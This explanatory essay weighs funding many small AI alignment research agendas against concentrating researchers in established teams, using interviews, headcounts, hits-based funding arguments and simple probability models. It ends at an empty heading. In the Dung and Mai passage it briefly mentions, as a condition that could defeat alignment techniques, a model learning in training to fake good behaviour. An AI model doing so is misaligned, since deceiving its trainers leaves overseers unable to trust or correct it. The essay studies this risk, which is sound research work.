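# Many small independent alignment projects versus concentrating talent in established teams

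## What is the choice, and why does a shortage of research leads force it?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on detecting when they don't. It is part of AI safety, which also covers misuse, security and policy. Some alignment researchers run experiments on current language models, others study how neural networks compute internally (interpretability), and a few work on mathematical theories of what a safe agent would be. Nobody has a method that the whole field trusts for aligning systems far more capable than people, and researchers disagree about which line of work is most likely to produce one.

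Donors give alignment research hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and its training programmes turn away most of the junior researchers who apply. But the field has few people who can decide what a newcomer should work on and then supervise the work. Funders therefore have to choose how to support everyone else. They can pay many small groups to try their own ideas, expecting most to fail, or they can help put people into teams that already have a direction and someone to teach it.

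In this debate, an agenda is a linked set of research questions with a stated reason why answering them would make AI safer. A small bet is a new agenda that one to about five people pursue outside an established team, with funding for months or a few years. An established team has several research leads, a record of results and lasting funding; it may belong to an AI company, a nonprofit, a university or a government body. A research lead can choose a research direction, justify it and supervise others who work on it. A research contributor carries out experiments or analysis within a direction that someone else has set.

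*How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (Rogers-Smith, 2022) takes the terms "lead" and "contributor" from the alignment researcher Rohin Shah. The two jobs overlap, since leads have to run experiments and contributors have to decide what to try next. But leads are valuable mainly for picking good projects, and contributors for finishing projects fast.

### Who has to choose

Funders face this choice most directly. The same grant can pay two people to test their own idea for a year, or pay an existing nonprofit to hire them. Small grants also take up the attention of grantmakers, who are few. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, cites an estimate of 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide.

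Training programmes face this choice when they select participants. MATS, a nonprofit that pairs junior researchers with mentors for about ten weeks, can look for people who will join existing teams or people who might start something new. In 2024 its staff decided to favour the first kind, but for autumn 2026 MATS opened a track for founders and field-builders. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2026), Garg mapped the projects on offer at four such programmes and called them "more like a bet than a menu".

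The choice is awkward for individuals because the advice conflicts. Rogers-Smith thought most people in the field would agree that anyone able to become a lead with good, novel agendas should do so. But Rogers-Smith's guide also warns students that pursuing their own ideas early is risky and usually means getting little mentorship. Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, complained that "job and funding incentives are biased against research ambition" and thanked people who had pursued ambitious directions that came to nothing.

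Plenty of arrangements fall between a small independent project and a job in an established team. A professor's group gives students a research lead and some freedom, on a university's timetable. Someone inside a large team can start a new agenda there. According to Rogers-Smith's guide, even research engineers at DeepMind in 2022 could lead a project if they persuaded their manager and collaborators that it was worth pursuing. Fellows at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have worked on questions such as subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to it. Anthropic also runs a residency for established technical leaders, which cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists as a paid placement of six weeks to six months. These arrangements make the choice less stark but don't remove it, because each still needs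 somebody to supervise the newcomer, or a decision to let the newcomer work without supervision.

### The claim that leads are the limit

In a short memo, *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, Ryan Kidd (2023), co-executive director of MATS, argued that the field should run more agendas at once, partly in case time was short and partly so that they would not all fail for the same reason. Kidd thought the supply of good research leads limited this more than money or engineers did. Much of the later discussion echoes this argument.

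The memo describes contributors as "a serial bottleneck" and leads as "a parallel bottleneck". If a lead has an agenda and two contributors, a third contributor may help finish that agenda sooner, but it takes a second lead to add a second agenda. The field should therefore train contributors if it aims to speed up existing agendas, but no number of contributors will give it more of them.

Kidd's first reason was how organisations had behaved. Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, had shrunk partly because it could not train or hire more research managers. Few new organisations had appeared despite enormous interest. Anthropic's safety teams were still small, although it was hiring heavily. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest groups in the field, ended a long hiring freeze only when a particular researcher joined, and then hired five people.

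The second reason was that alignment offers little "ground truth", meaning few experiments can settle whether a research direction was worth taking. Somebody therefore has to have a worked-out view of what could go wrong with AI and how the research would prevent it. That person also has to judge whether a result would help people build dangerous systems faster and revise the plan when the technology changes, and a contributor following last year's instructions can't do any of these things.

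Contributors are easier to find than leads. Coding bootcamps can train many of them because the tutors need to know machine learning, which many people do, and need not be alignment researchers. 80,000 Hours' career review *AI safety technical research* says a strong software engineer could apply for contributor roles at once, while the route it suggests to becoming a lead goes through a top-ten doctoral programme.

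This evidence is thin. The memo is a list of points for discussion, and its cases are anecdotes. Anthropic's safety teams might have been small in 2023 because the company preferred to spend elsewhere. The MIRI case is the most persuasive, since the money and willing applicants presumably existed before the freeze ended and one person's arrival seems to have made the difference, but it is only one case. Kidd also runs a programme meant to produce researchers, some of them future leads. The claim may still be right, but it needed testing, and Kidd's own organisation later tested it.

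### What hiring managers and funders told MATS

For *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 people in the winter and spring of 2024: senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders, strategists, social scientists and policy experts. The interviews lasted between 30 minutes and two hours. Everyone spoke anonymously, and the report summarises their consensus rather than tallying their answers.

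The interviewers sorted researchers into three types. Connectors think conceptually, tie theory to current experiments and start new research directions. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, is one example. Iterators are fast, careful experimenters who use their latest results to decide what to try next. Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers but are best at managing people and projects.

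The word "lead" covers both choosing a research direction and supervising people, and someone may be good at only one of these. A Connector may be able to choose a direction but have no talent for supervision, while an Amplifier may supervise well but have no direction to offer. Several interviewees at growing organisations thought that people with research vision tended to lack collaborative skill, and they wanted that skill more for their open posts. An experienced Iterator can become a lead, though usually in a direction that someone else started.

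Iterators were in the strongest demand in 2024. The safety teams of the big AI companies and organisations with fewer than ten staff wanted them most, while organisations of 10 to 30 people most wanted Amplifiers. Hardly any organisation wanted Connectors, unless an experienced one with a strong record approached it. One interviewee said there were already many "idea guys" whose ideas were not very good. Funders of independent researchers said they had enough talented applicants, and would rather see proposals within a few promising directions than "a profusion of speculative new agendas".

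That looks bad for small bets, but the way existing teams are set up partly explains it. Most small organisations exist to pursue one Connector's vision, so a second Connector has no obvious place there. Existing teams do not hire people to compete with their own plans, so their demand would probably be low even if new agendas were valuable. The funders' preference is harder to discount.

yams and colleagues, including Kidd, began the project to investigate an often-repeated claim, which Kidd had also made, that research leadership is the main limit on AI safety. In a footnote, they report that they found it "somewhat, though not entirely, accurate". It held mostly for mid-sized organisations short of leadership time, while small organisations had enough ideas. Even in the mid-sized organisations, soft skills often mattered more than deep insight.

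The second round gave the claim more support. In the fourth quarter of 2025, John Teichman conducted 23 interviews for MATS with hiring managers, research leads and funders, and wrote the report. Interviewees repeatedly complained that there were too few senior people to supervise junior ones. Each senior researcher could mentor only a limited number of people before quality fell, so organisations with money to hire still held back and took only people who needed almost no supervision. They relied on references from trusted colleagues who had worked with the candidate, because a bad hire would use up senior researchers' limited time. A three-month fellowship was often too short to show whether someone could work independently or only did well under close direction. A funder considering a small grant has to make the same judgement, usually with less evidence.

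Some large organisations had supervisors with time to spare but could not hire because of internal headcount limits, so mentoring is not the constraint everywhere. The interviewees still wanted Iterators, but most of the technical organisations thought Connectors would be more valuable within two years, as AI took over the daily running of experiments. If they are right, the shortage of contributors will ease before the shortage of leads does.

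MATS describes the 2025 work as "a synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study", and the same caution applies to both rounds of interviews. MATS picked the organisations, and nobody has systematically checked the 2024 forecasts. When a reader asked how the forecasts had held up, the reply was an impression that the three types were still sound and the emphasis was shifting. There is also little other evidence to compare with these interviews. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that research by BlueDot, another training organisation, pointed the same way, but warns that most of the public evidence outside grantmaking comes from Kidd and MATS.

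### How many people, and how many arriving

The most detailed headcount, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, September 2025), lists 67 active organisations doing technical AI safety work, with the equivalent of 604 full-time staff. It counts about 500 more people in policy, governance and advocacy. A similar estimate for 2022 was 300 people in technical work and 100 in the other areas. The fitted growth rates on the technical side were 24% a year for organisations and 21% for staff.

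The list also shows that the field already does both. More than half of the active technical organisations have five people or fewer, and together they employ about a fifth of the staff. Six organisations, the largest being the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, employ about a third.

The totals are probably too low. McAleese estimated team sizes from websites, LinkedIn and published work. One reader inferred, because earlier figures kept rising, that the count might be missing a third to a half of the people. Another objected that McAleese had counted employees of safety organisations, which leaves out academics who do the work without the label. Counts for the AI companies also depend heavily on who is included. McAleese estimates that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have 85 technical safety staff in total. Olson (2026), in the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety.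 Headcounts Don't*, thought the leading companies' safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* reports the underlying figure as roughly 373 out of more than 11,000 at those three companies and xAI, with no definition of who counts. As of spring 2026, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* had found no reliable headcount for that year.

Even after a generous correction, there are far fewer new posts than people training for them. The same review expects 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish technical research programmes in 2026, even though many of those programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Growth of 21% on 604 posts adds about 130 posts a year, or about 250 if the base is doubled. Some fellows will attend two programmes and some will return to other careers. The true growth rate may also be higher than McAleese's estimate, because the model assumed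 that every organisation has had its present staff since its founding year. Still, these numbers give no reason to think that established teams, at their present rate of growth, could take most of the people now being trained.

Kidd's figures for MATS in late 2025 show a similar pattern, with applications from would-be fellows growing 1.8 times a year and the number of working researchers only 1.25 times. But applications from would-be mentors were growing even faster, at 2.2 times a year, which is surprising in a field short of mentors. According to Kidd, in *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, the programme accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but only 27% of those who applied for winter 2026, while its acceptance rate for fellows fell from 33% to 4.3% between the summers of 2022 and 2025. The low rate for mentors could mean that most applicants are not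 yet ready to lead, or that MATS has more good mentors than it has money and space for. By summer 2026 it was placing about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, so supervision is scarce only after the programme, when the 120 fellows look for someone to work under.

### Two answers to the same shortage

Supporters of many small projects can argue from the same facts. Nobody knows which direction will work, and it is very hard to tell in advance who can start a new one, so the way to find these people is to let more of them try. Established teams don't have room for the researchers now finishing their training, and teams built around one founder's vision have little use for someone with a different one. Researchers who wait for a place may never get to choose a direction, which is a skill a lead has to learn. A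 year of funding for two or three people costs little compared with the value of a new agenda that works. If most of the groups fail, the field has lost some money and time but has found a few leads it would otherwise have missed.

The case for concentration is that people are scarcer than money. Small independent projects take up researchers, some of whom would have done good work under a capable lead. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research made this point in reply to Braun, judging that interpretability had probably been bad for AI safety overall because of what the people drawn into it could have been doing instead. Most researchers fresh from a fellowship cannot yet tell a promising direction from a dead end. The field has so little ground truth that they may work for a year without finding out which they chose, whereas an experienced lead would tell them within a week. Under a lead, they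 would also add to work that others will use and learn how the lead makes decisions, which people in the field seldom write down. On this view, the way to get more research agendas in five years is to place junior researchers with the best leads now and let those who outgrow their leads start new agendas.

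## Why would a field accept that most new agendas fail?

To make many small bets on alignment research, donors have to fund projects that they expect to fail. Holden Karnofsky made the general argument for doing this in 2016, while running the Open Philanthropy Project, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. In this approach, now usually called hits-based funding, donors choose projects for their chance of a very large success and accept that most will fail. Karnofsky was open to funding work with a more than 90% chance of failing.

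### Why a good portfolio contains mostly failures

Karnofsky starts from expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose one $1 million grant will certainly prevent 500 deaths, while another has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and will otherwise achieve nothing. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, so a donor who cares only about the average has no reason to prefer the safe one.

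The next claim is that payoffs are heavy-tailed, meaning a few successes account for most of the total value. Karnofsky's examples include the Rockefeller Foundation's support for farming research, which led to the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick, who alone paid for the crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. One success of that size could make up for many failed grants. But Karnofsky picked these cases because they succeeded, so they can't show how often such grants succeed.

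Measured returns give firmer support. *Nurturing Breakthroughs* (2007) discusses very uneven returns from university patents, new drugs and technology start-ups. The degree of unevenness is less clear. In a sample of about 800 valuable patents, the economist F. M. Scherer found that a log-normal distribution fitted well and a power law did not. Both distributions produce a few huge values, but the largest are less extreme under a log-normal. There is no comparable distribution for alignment agendas because nobody can yet put a value on their results.

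Heavy tails justify many failures only if donors can't pick the winners in advance, and Karnofsky doubts that they can. Ideas that experts favour often already have funding, so the best remaining opportunities tend to look weak or strange. Private donors can back these because they don't have to make a profit or convince the public. But Karnofsky doesn't think all long shots are equally good. In his ideal grant, a staff member who knows the field deeply wants to support a strong leader with few conditions. This standard favours risky work by capable people, and most newcomers to alignment have yet to show that they can lead.

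*Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026) provides some evidence on how well funders pick. Gracia took the biomedical topics that each of eight funders named in the most grants and counted how many tripled their yearly number of papers within three years and reached at least 100 papers a year. Depending on the funder, 20.8% to 35.8% of the topics did so, compared with 22.3% expected from random picks from the same pool of candidates. This is weak evidence, because the funders were not trying to forecast growth and a fashionable topic can grow without being valuable. Gracia's own forecasting tool scored 70.8%, but Gracia developed it already knowing which topics had grown, so the score may overstate how predictable growth is.

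Committees may also avoid long shots even when they could recognise good ones. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) describes a study which found that European Research Council panels favoured applicants with conventional records over those with a history of high-risk research. Most of the bias arose in the first round, when panellists saw only a short proposal and a CV. Karnofsky wanted few people involved in each decision because a compromise among many people is usually defensible but rarely produces an extraordinary bet.

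### The alignment versions

The argument for variety in alignment can rest on uncertainty about future AI as well as on the size of the payoffs. Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, pointed out that safety researchers have to guess what advanced systems will be like. They might resemble current systems or work quite differently, and they might be one unified agent or many separate parts. Researchers also disagree about method, for instance whether to define a concept such as "harm" directly or have the system learn it from people. Work based on a wrong guess may be useless even if it is done well.

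An agenda's value depends partly on what everyone else is doing. Krakovna thought MIRI's controversial theoretical research was worth having because no other group shared its combination of assumptions. Krakovna also suggested that funders might reject poor proposals and hold a lottery among the rest. A lottery makes sense if reviewers can recognise bad proposals but can't rank the good ones.

Kidd's 2023 memo gives five reasons for running agendas in parallel. Kidd argued that time may be short, that agendas should have "decorrelated failure modes", and that the field has no agreed framework and needs more plans, especially for the worst cases. Kidd also argued that new funders want knowledgeable people to run organisations and may choose worse leaders if none are available, and that organisations should stay small because growing beyond what their managers can handle dilutes their vision.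 The case for more plans that fail in different ways is close to Krakovna's argument. The points about funders and managers would support new organisations even if they all worked on the same agenda.

Kidd later disputed the objection that new founders would add little because the field has too few good ideas to employ many more people, and listed agendas that could absorb them. Kidd added that a shortage of ideas would itself be a reason for a hits-based approach, with prizes, incubators for new agendas and programmes for neglected approaches. This reply is good if ideas are scarce because few people have tried to produce them, but much weaker if the reason is that producing them takes a rare skill or that reviewers can't tell which existing ideas are good.

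### What fifty long shots add up to

Suppose a field funds fifty agendas, each with a 2% chance of success, and that these chances are independent, so one agenda's failure doesn't change the others' chances. The probability that all fifty fail is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The field therefore has about a 64% chance of at least one success, even though each agenda looks almost certain to fail. These percentages are invented, as nobody knows the real ones.

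The chance of at least one success depends heavily on whether the agendas are independent. Suppose all fifty rest on one assumption that has a 50% chance of being false, and all fail if it is. Each agenda has a 4% chance if the assumption is true, so its overall chance is still 2%. But the chance of at least one success is half of 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 44%. Doubling the number of agendas to a hundred raises this only to 49%, compared with 87% if they were independent. As long as they all share the assumption, no number of agendas can raise it above 50%.

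The fifty could also divide into groups, each with an assumption of its own that is equally likely to be true or false:

| How the fifty agendas divide | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| One group, one assumption | 44% |
| Two groups of 25 | 54% |
| Five groups of ten | 60% |
| Ten groups of five | 62% |
| Fully independent | 64% |

Most of the gain comes from the first few different assumptions, so a field with five gets nearly all the benefit of full independence and does not need fifty unrelated theories of alignment. But fifty new projects may not produce even five different assumptions if newcomers have learned from the same mentors and reading lists.

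*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) looks for this kind of overlap in existing work. It checks seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in AI ability or a model learning early in training to fake good behaviour. Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models: learning from human ratings, learning from another AI's ratings, and having a weaker model supervise a stronger one. The last two are vulnerable to the same six conditions, and learning from human ratings is vulnerable to five of those six. Six of the seven techniques could fail if a model carried the wrong lesson from its training into new situations.

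These are the judgements of two researchers who call their analysis exploratory, but their advice follows from the arithmetic. They would often prioritise research on a less reliable technique that fails for different reasons over a more reliable one that fails along with the rest. In their example, ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but would be no better than one safeguard if they always failed together.

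### Ten small bets or one team

Now suppose the same money could pay for either ten small bets or one established team with a 10% chance of success. If each bet has a 2% chance and they are independent, the chance of at least one success is 18%, well above the team's. At 1% each, it is 9.6%, slightly below the team's. The break-even point is about 1.05% per bet. A shared assumption matters less here than it did with fifty bets. In the 2% case, it lowers the chance from 18% to 17%, because two of the ten bets would rarely both have succeeded anyway.

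The comparison depends on how much a project's chance of success rises when its budget grows tenfold. If it rises from 2% to 10%, extra money has diminishing returns within a project, and the funder should spread it across several. If it rises from 1% to 10%, splitting the money gains nothing. Nobody can estimate these chances to within a factor of two, so reasonable funders can disagree. They also have to count people, because ten small projects may use more of the field's scarce research leads than one established team with the same total budget.

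### The best of many attempts

So far, every success has counted the same. Suppose instead that agendas vary in value and the field mainly needs one that is very good. More attempts will raise the expected value of the best agenda, but the size of the increase depends on the upper tail of the distribution.

In a normal distribution (the bell curve), which has thin tails, the best of 10 draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, according to *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. The best of 50 is 2.25 above, and the best of 100 is 2.51. For n draws the figure cannot exceed √(2 ln n), which grows slowly. If the values of agendas were normally distributed with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, the best of 10 would be worth about 14.6 on average and the best of 100 about 17.5. Funding 100 agendas instead of 10 would cost ten times as much, and the best one would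 be about 20% better.

Making more attempts is more worthwhile when outcomes have a heavy tail. De Treville, Petty and Wager (2014), in *Economies of Extremes*, use a result from extreme value statistics. When the number of draws is already large, multiplying it by α multiplies the expected best outcome by about α^γ, where γ is the tail index, which is zero for a normal distribution and higher for heavier tails. With lottery tickets, the expected best grows almost in line with the number bought, because each ticket is another chance at the jackpot. De Treville and colleagues estimated γ at about 0.4 from 2,037 American companies that had venture capital backing when they went public. At that value, doubling the number of attempts would improve the expected best by 32%, and making ten times as many would make it about 2.5 times as good. These gains are much larger than under thin tails, though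 the expected best still grows more slowly than the cost.

One study examined a European venture capital firm that received 3,631 proposals over 11 years, evaluated about 700 and invested in 35. The firm turned away another 66 that looked interesting because its staff had no time to evaluate them. The study's model implies that evaluating those 66 as well would have raised the value of the firm's investments by about 3.5%. For an average American fund, that gain would be roughly $5 million, and the salaries would cost less than $500,000.

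The comparison makes small bets look better than they are, because evaluating a deal took the firm about a week of one person's time, while an alignment funder may have to pay for a year of research to find out whether an agenda is any good. The formula also applies only if the extra attempts are as promising as the earlier ones. When they are less promising, de Treville and colleagues count each one as a fraction of an attempt. If new applicants are a quarter as likely as earlier ones to produce something exceptional, four of them add as much as one earlier applicant but need four times the money.

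### Funding that forgives early failure

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) tested whether scientists produce more major work when their funder tolerates failure, by comparing two ways of funding American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, appointed investigators for five years at a time, let them change direction and was forgiving at the first review. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder, typically paid for a specified project over a shorter period, and poor results made renewal unlikely.

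Because HHMI chose scientists who were already doing very well, Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 HHMI investigators with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. They weighted the prizewinners to make the two groups' earlier records similar, then measured how each group's output changed after the HHMI appointments.

The HHMI investigators published about 39% more papers than the comparison predicted, and nearly twice as many papers in the most cited 1%. They also published about a third more papers that were cited less than their least-cited work from before their appointment, after adjusting for the papers' age. If the funding had encouraged them to take bigger risks, we would expect this increase in both hits and flops.

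Tolerance of failure may not explain the whole difference, because HHMI also offered prestige, freedom and generous funding, and its selectors may have seen promise that earlier publications did not reveal. For alignment, the more important limit is that HHMI's investigators were distinguished scientists who already ran laboratories. The study is good evidence for giving proven research leads, including those inside established teams, several years and room to fail, but funders can learn little from it about what two people fresh from a fellowship would do with the same freedom.

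### Recognising a success

A venture capitalist eventually learns what an investment was worth, when somebody buys the company or its shares. Alignment agendas have no such price, and Kidd notes in the memo how little ground truth the field has. In the earlier example of fifty independent agendas, one should succeed on average. If one in ten of the failures looks like a success, the field will have about five false successes for each real one, and funding more agendas doesn't improve that ratio. The field could also miss real successes. If it overlooks half of them, its chance of finding at least one falls from 64% to 39%.

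The same difficulty affects attempts to judge hits-based funding by its record. *How many hits does hits-based giving get* proposed a study of how often such grants succeed. *Regranting in 2026* holds that a few successes can prove the worth of Manifund's regranting programme, which gives individuals a budget for making grants. It cites $143,000 that helped start the research group Timaeus in August 2023. Timaeus grew and eventually merged with Resolution, a new alignment organisation that received $160 million.

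A few successes can justify a whole programme if they are large enough and somebody counts the cost of the failures. But a big second grant shows only that another funder believed in the group, not that its research made AI safer. *Nurturing Breakthroughs* warns that any assessment of research over a period with few major discoveries will be unreliable. Supporters of small bets can therefore dismiss several years without a success as inconclusive, and critics can do the same with an early success.

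### When a failed project does harm

Unlike a failed investment, which loses at most the money put in, a failed alignment project can also do harm. This is one reason Karnofsky wanted grantmakers to consider the worst plausible outcome as well as the best. Kidd warns in the memo that much of the alignment research people could start immediately is "dual-use", meaning it could also help someone build more capable AI. A method that doesn't work can also do harm if it leads a company to believe that a dangerous system is safe to release.

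Even a small risk of harm can substantially reduce the expected benefit of funding many agendas. Suppose each of fifty agendas has a 2% chance of success and a separate 1% chance of doing as much harm as a success would do good. The expected benefit falls by half, and the chance that at least one agenda does such harm is 39%. If harms are heavy-tailed too, a single harmful agenda could outweigh several successes. Funders can screen proposals and ask researchers to consult someone before publishing risky results. But screening requires experienced judgement, so even an unsupervised project needs some of a research lead's time.

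### Bets of the right size

A small project also needs enough people and money to test its idea. If the test takes eight people and a great deal of computing power, ten teams of two with small budgets will all fail. Some agendas need little more than time to think, or experiments on small models, and these suit small projects well.

The ideas that fail for unusual reasons may often be the expensive ones. Dung and Mai judged Scientist AI to be among the techniques least likely to fail alongside standard methods. It is a proposal for a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own. Its long-term plan involves training models from scratch, and they suggest that a well-resourced public project might be better placed to pursue it than a company under competitive pressure. They also see promise in debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, and think the leading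 AI companies are well placed to develop it. A small group could work on the theory of either idea, but probably couldn't test it on the most capable systems.

One large team can therefore be a hits-based bet too. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving says it wanted to "bet big from the start" with its $160 million grant to Resolution, its largest for AI safety. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, was the first author of the 2018 paper that proposed debate. The money could have paid for more than 1,100 grants the size of the one that helped start Timaeus, if the field had enough people worth funding. A donor can accept Karnofsky's whole argument and still give everything to one team, if that team has a better chance of success than the small projects it displaces.

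## Would more parallel agendas bring a solution sooner, and how many should there be?

More agendas can make it more likely that one eventually works. Alignment researchers also care about how soon one works, because AI companies keep building more capable systems in the meantime. In 2023 Nate Soares of MIRI argued that adding researchers, even very good ones, might not bring a solution much sooner.

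Soares's reason was that skilled alignment researchers don't "stack". Researchers stack if adding more of them produces a result sooner because their work combines. Ideally, a team four times as large finishes in about a quarter of the time. Soares saw little sign of this among people with research visions of their own. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Paul Christiano had research programmes that did not help each other, and the arrival of John Wentworth, another independent-minded researcher, sped up neither. A researcher of this kind might go twice as fast with support staff and one or two colleagues who saw the problem the same way, but the next person with the same drive would usually start a new agenda.

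Suppose that every agenda would succeed, but only after 30 years of work. The first will finish 30 years after it starts, even if others start alongside it. The field is short of serial time, the calendar time that a line of research needs however many people work on it. Soares offered this as a deliberately crude model, accepted that real agendas differ in length, and did not object to researchers spreading out. New fields often grow that way, and one of the new agendas might be the right one.

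Soares based his claim that researchers don't stack mostly on his impression of the field, plus several failed attempts to get people who could lead research to lead it in the same direction. One reader replied that a good researcher should expect to fail at this many times, since coordinating people is a separate skill. The historical examples are also inconclusive. Soares mentioned Einstein and the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck as visionaries who went their own way, but another reader thought that collaborators had greatly amplified both. Someone else pointed out that people remember the Apollo programme but forget Japan's Fifth Generation computing project, which also put many talented people on one problem but produced very little.

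### What happens when completion times vary

The most important objection was to the assumption that each agenda takes a fixed 30 years. If nobody knows how long each agenda will take, some will take less time than average, and the field needs only the first one to finish. Starting more agendas then brings the expected date forward even if researchers don't help each other.

One reader suggested an exponential distribution, in which an unfinished agenda has the same chance of succeeding each year, however long people have already worked on it. With a mean of 30 years, that chance is about 3.3% a year. Four independent agendas have about four times the chance of producing a success in any short period, so the expected wait for the first success falls to 30/4, or 7.5 years. With n agendas, the expected wait is 30/n years, the same as if all n researchers worked on one agenda and progressed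 n times as fast as one researcher would.

This is too optimistic for most research. With 20 agendas, the expected wait would be 18 months, and an agenda that began last week would be as likely to succeed this month as one with 20 years of work behind it. Researchers usually have to build a tool, run the experiment, find out what was wrong with it and try again, in that order. Another reader also noted that a field can benefit from running many projects even though each needs some minimum time.

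A more plausible model therefore gives each agenda ten years of unavoidable work followed by an exponential wait with a mean of 20 years. The average for one agenda is still 30 years. For n independent agendas, the expected time to the first success is 10 + 20/n years, which never falls below ten.

The alternative is to put the same n people on one agenda. Suppose the team's speed grows with the square root of its size. A team of four would then work twice as fast as one person, and a team of 100 would work ten times as fast.

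| People | Separate agendas, each taking exactly 30 years | Separate agendas, exponential times | Separate agendas, ten years plus an exponential wait | One team, speed growing with the square root of its size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 years | 30 years | 30 years | 30 years |
| 4 | 30 | 7.5 | 15 | 15 |
| 20 | 30 | 1.5 | 11 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 30 | 0.3 | 10.2 | 3 |

With the ten-year minimum, two or three people do slightly better working apart, four do equally well either way, and more than four do better together. Larger groups benefit from working together because a faster team can shorten the first ten years, which extra agendas can't do.

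These numbers are invented, but they show two things someone would have to know to choose: how much of the work has to happen in sequence, and how much adding people speeds up a team. A reader commenting on the post asked whether anyone had tried to estimate the first for alignment, and nobody offered a figure. On the second, if Soares is right that help can only double a visionary's speed, a team of 20 would take 15 years, and 20 separate agendas would reach a solution sooner.

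It also matters whether the agendas' delays are independent. Several may depend on the same advance, such as a better way to read what a neural network is computing. Suppose half of the uncertain 20 years is a delay of this kind, common to every agenda. The expected time to a solution with 20 agendas then rises from 11 years to 20.5.

### A few teams can beat both extremes

The people need not all work alone or all work together. In the model with a ten-year minimum and square-root stacking, 20 people do best as two teams of ten:

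| How 20 people divide | Expected time to first success | Chance of success within five years |
|---|---|---|
| One team of 20 | 6.7 years | 46% |
| Two teams of ten | 6.3 years | 44% |
| Four teams of five | 6.7 years | 21% |
| Twenty people working alone | 11 years | 0% |

The best number of teams here is the uncertain part of the work divided by the fixed part, which is 20/10, or two, regardless of how many people there are in total. If each agenda needed only five years of fixed work and had an uncertain wait averaging 25 years, the best number would be five. The number also rises if adding people to a team speeds it up less. If a team's speed grows only with the fourth root of its size, so that 16 people work just twice as fast as one, the best number in the original example is six instead of two.

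So uncertainty about how long research takes is a good reason to have several agendas, but it would justify a separate agenda for every researcher only if stacking were very weak or there were very little unavoidable work.

A deadline changes the answer again. If the field had only five years, 20 people working alone would have no chance in this example, since even the luckiest would need ten years. One large team would have a slightly better chance than two, although two have the shorter expected time. Trying everything at once, which people who expect powerful AI soon sometimes argue for, works if some agendas could succeed quickly. But if they all need a long run of sequential work, a short deadline favours speeding up a few of them.

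Several readers doubted that agendas are independent of each other. One thought that even failed work maps the problem, so that later researchers start closer to a solution. Another compared the agendas to tunnels dug from opposite sides of a mountain, which might meet even though neither crew can see the other. Soares allowed that the workable paths might become visible only to people who had grown up with the partial successes and failures of earlier ones. In that case the field could need several generations of researchers, and the early agendas would be valuable even if none of them succeeded.

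### Where should the next researcher go?

These calculations treat every agenda as equally promising. In practice, most researchers may agree that one approach looks best, which makes it less obvious why anyone should work on another. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Kitcher (1990) worked out when a community should have some members work on an approach that everyone thinks is worse.

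One of Kitcher's examples is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysical calculations seemed to show that no force could move the continents, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory. Kitcher accepts that each of them may have chosen unreasonably as an individual. Geology was still better off for having them, because the calculations might have been wrong, as they turned out to be.

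In the mathematical version, chemists want to find the structure of a molecule and can use either of two methods. A method's chance of success rises with the number of people using it, but each additional person adds less than the one before. Kitcher writes this chance as p(1 − e^(−kn)) for n people, where p is the method's chance of success with unlimited effort and k measures how quickly the chance approaches p as people are added.

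Suppose there are 20 researchers and two approaches, and k is 0.1 for both. With unlimited effort, the first approach has a 60% chance of working and the second a 20% chance. Suppose also that at most one can work, so the community's chance of success is the sum of the two approaches' chances.

If everyone joins the first approach, the chance of success is 0.6(1 − e^(−2)), or 0.519. The twentieth person contributes less than one percentage point of that, but would add 1.9 points as the first person on the second approach. The community should therefore move people to the second approach until moving another would no longer raise the overall chance of success. This leaves about 15 people on the first approach and 5 on the second, for a chance of 0.545.

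The gain is 2.6 percentage points, but putting too many researchers on the second approach eliminates it. Ten researchers on each approach give only 0.506, which is worse than ignoring the second approach. The first 11 researchers should all join the better approach, and only the twelfth does more good by starting the other. A small field should therefore concentrate on its best approach and start less promising ones as it grows.

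Much of the gain comes from assuming that the two approaches are mutually exclusive, so that the second works only where the first would have failed. If they were independent, both might work, and some of the effort on the second would be wasted. The best split would then be 19 and 1, and it would beat full concentration by less than a tenth of a percentage point. So a weaker agenda deserves substantial effort if it would succeed where the favourite fails, but much less if it only takes a different approach.

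### When an approach needs a minimum team

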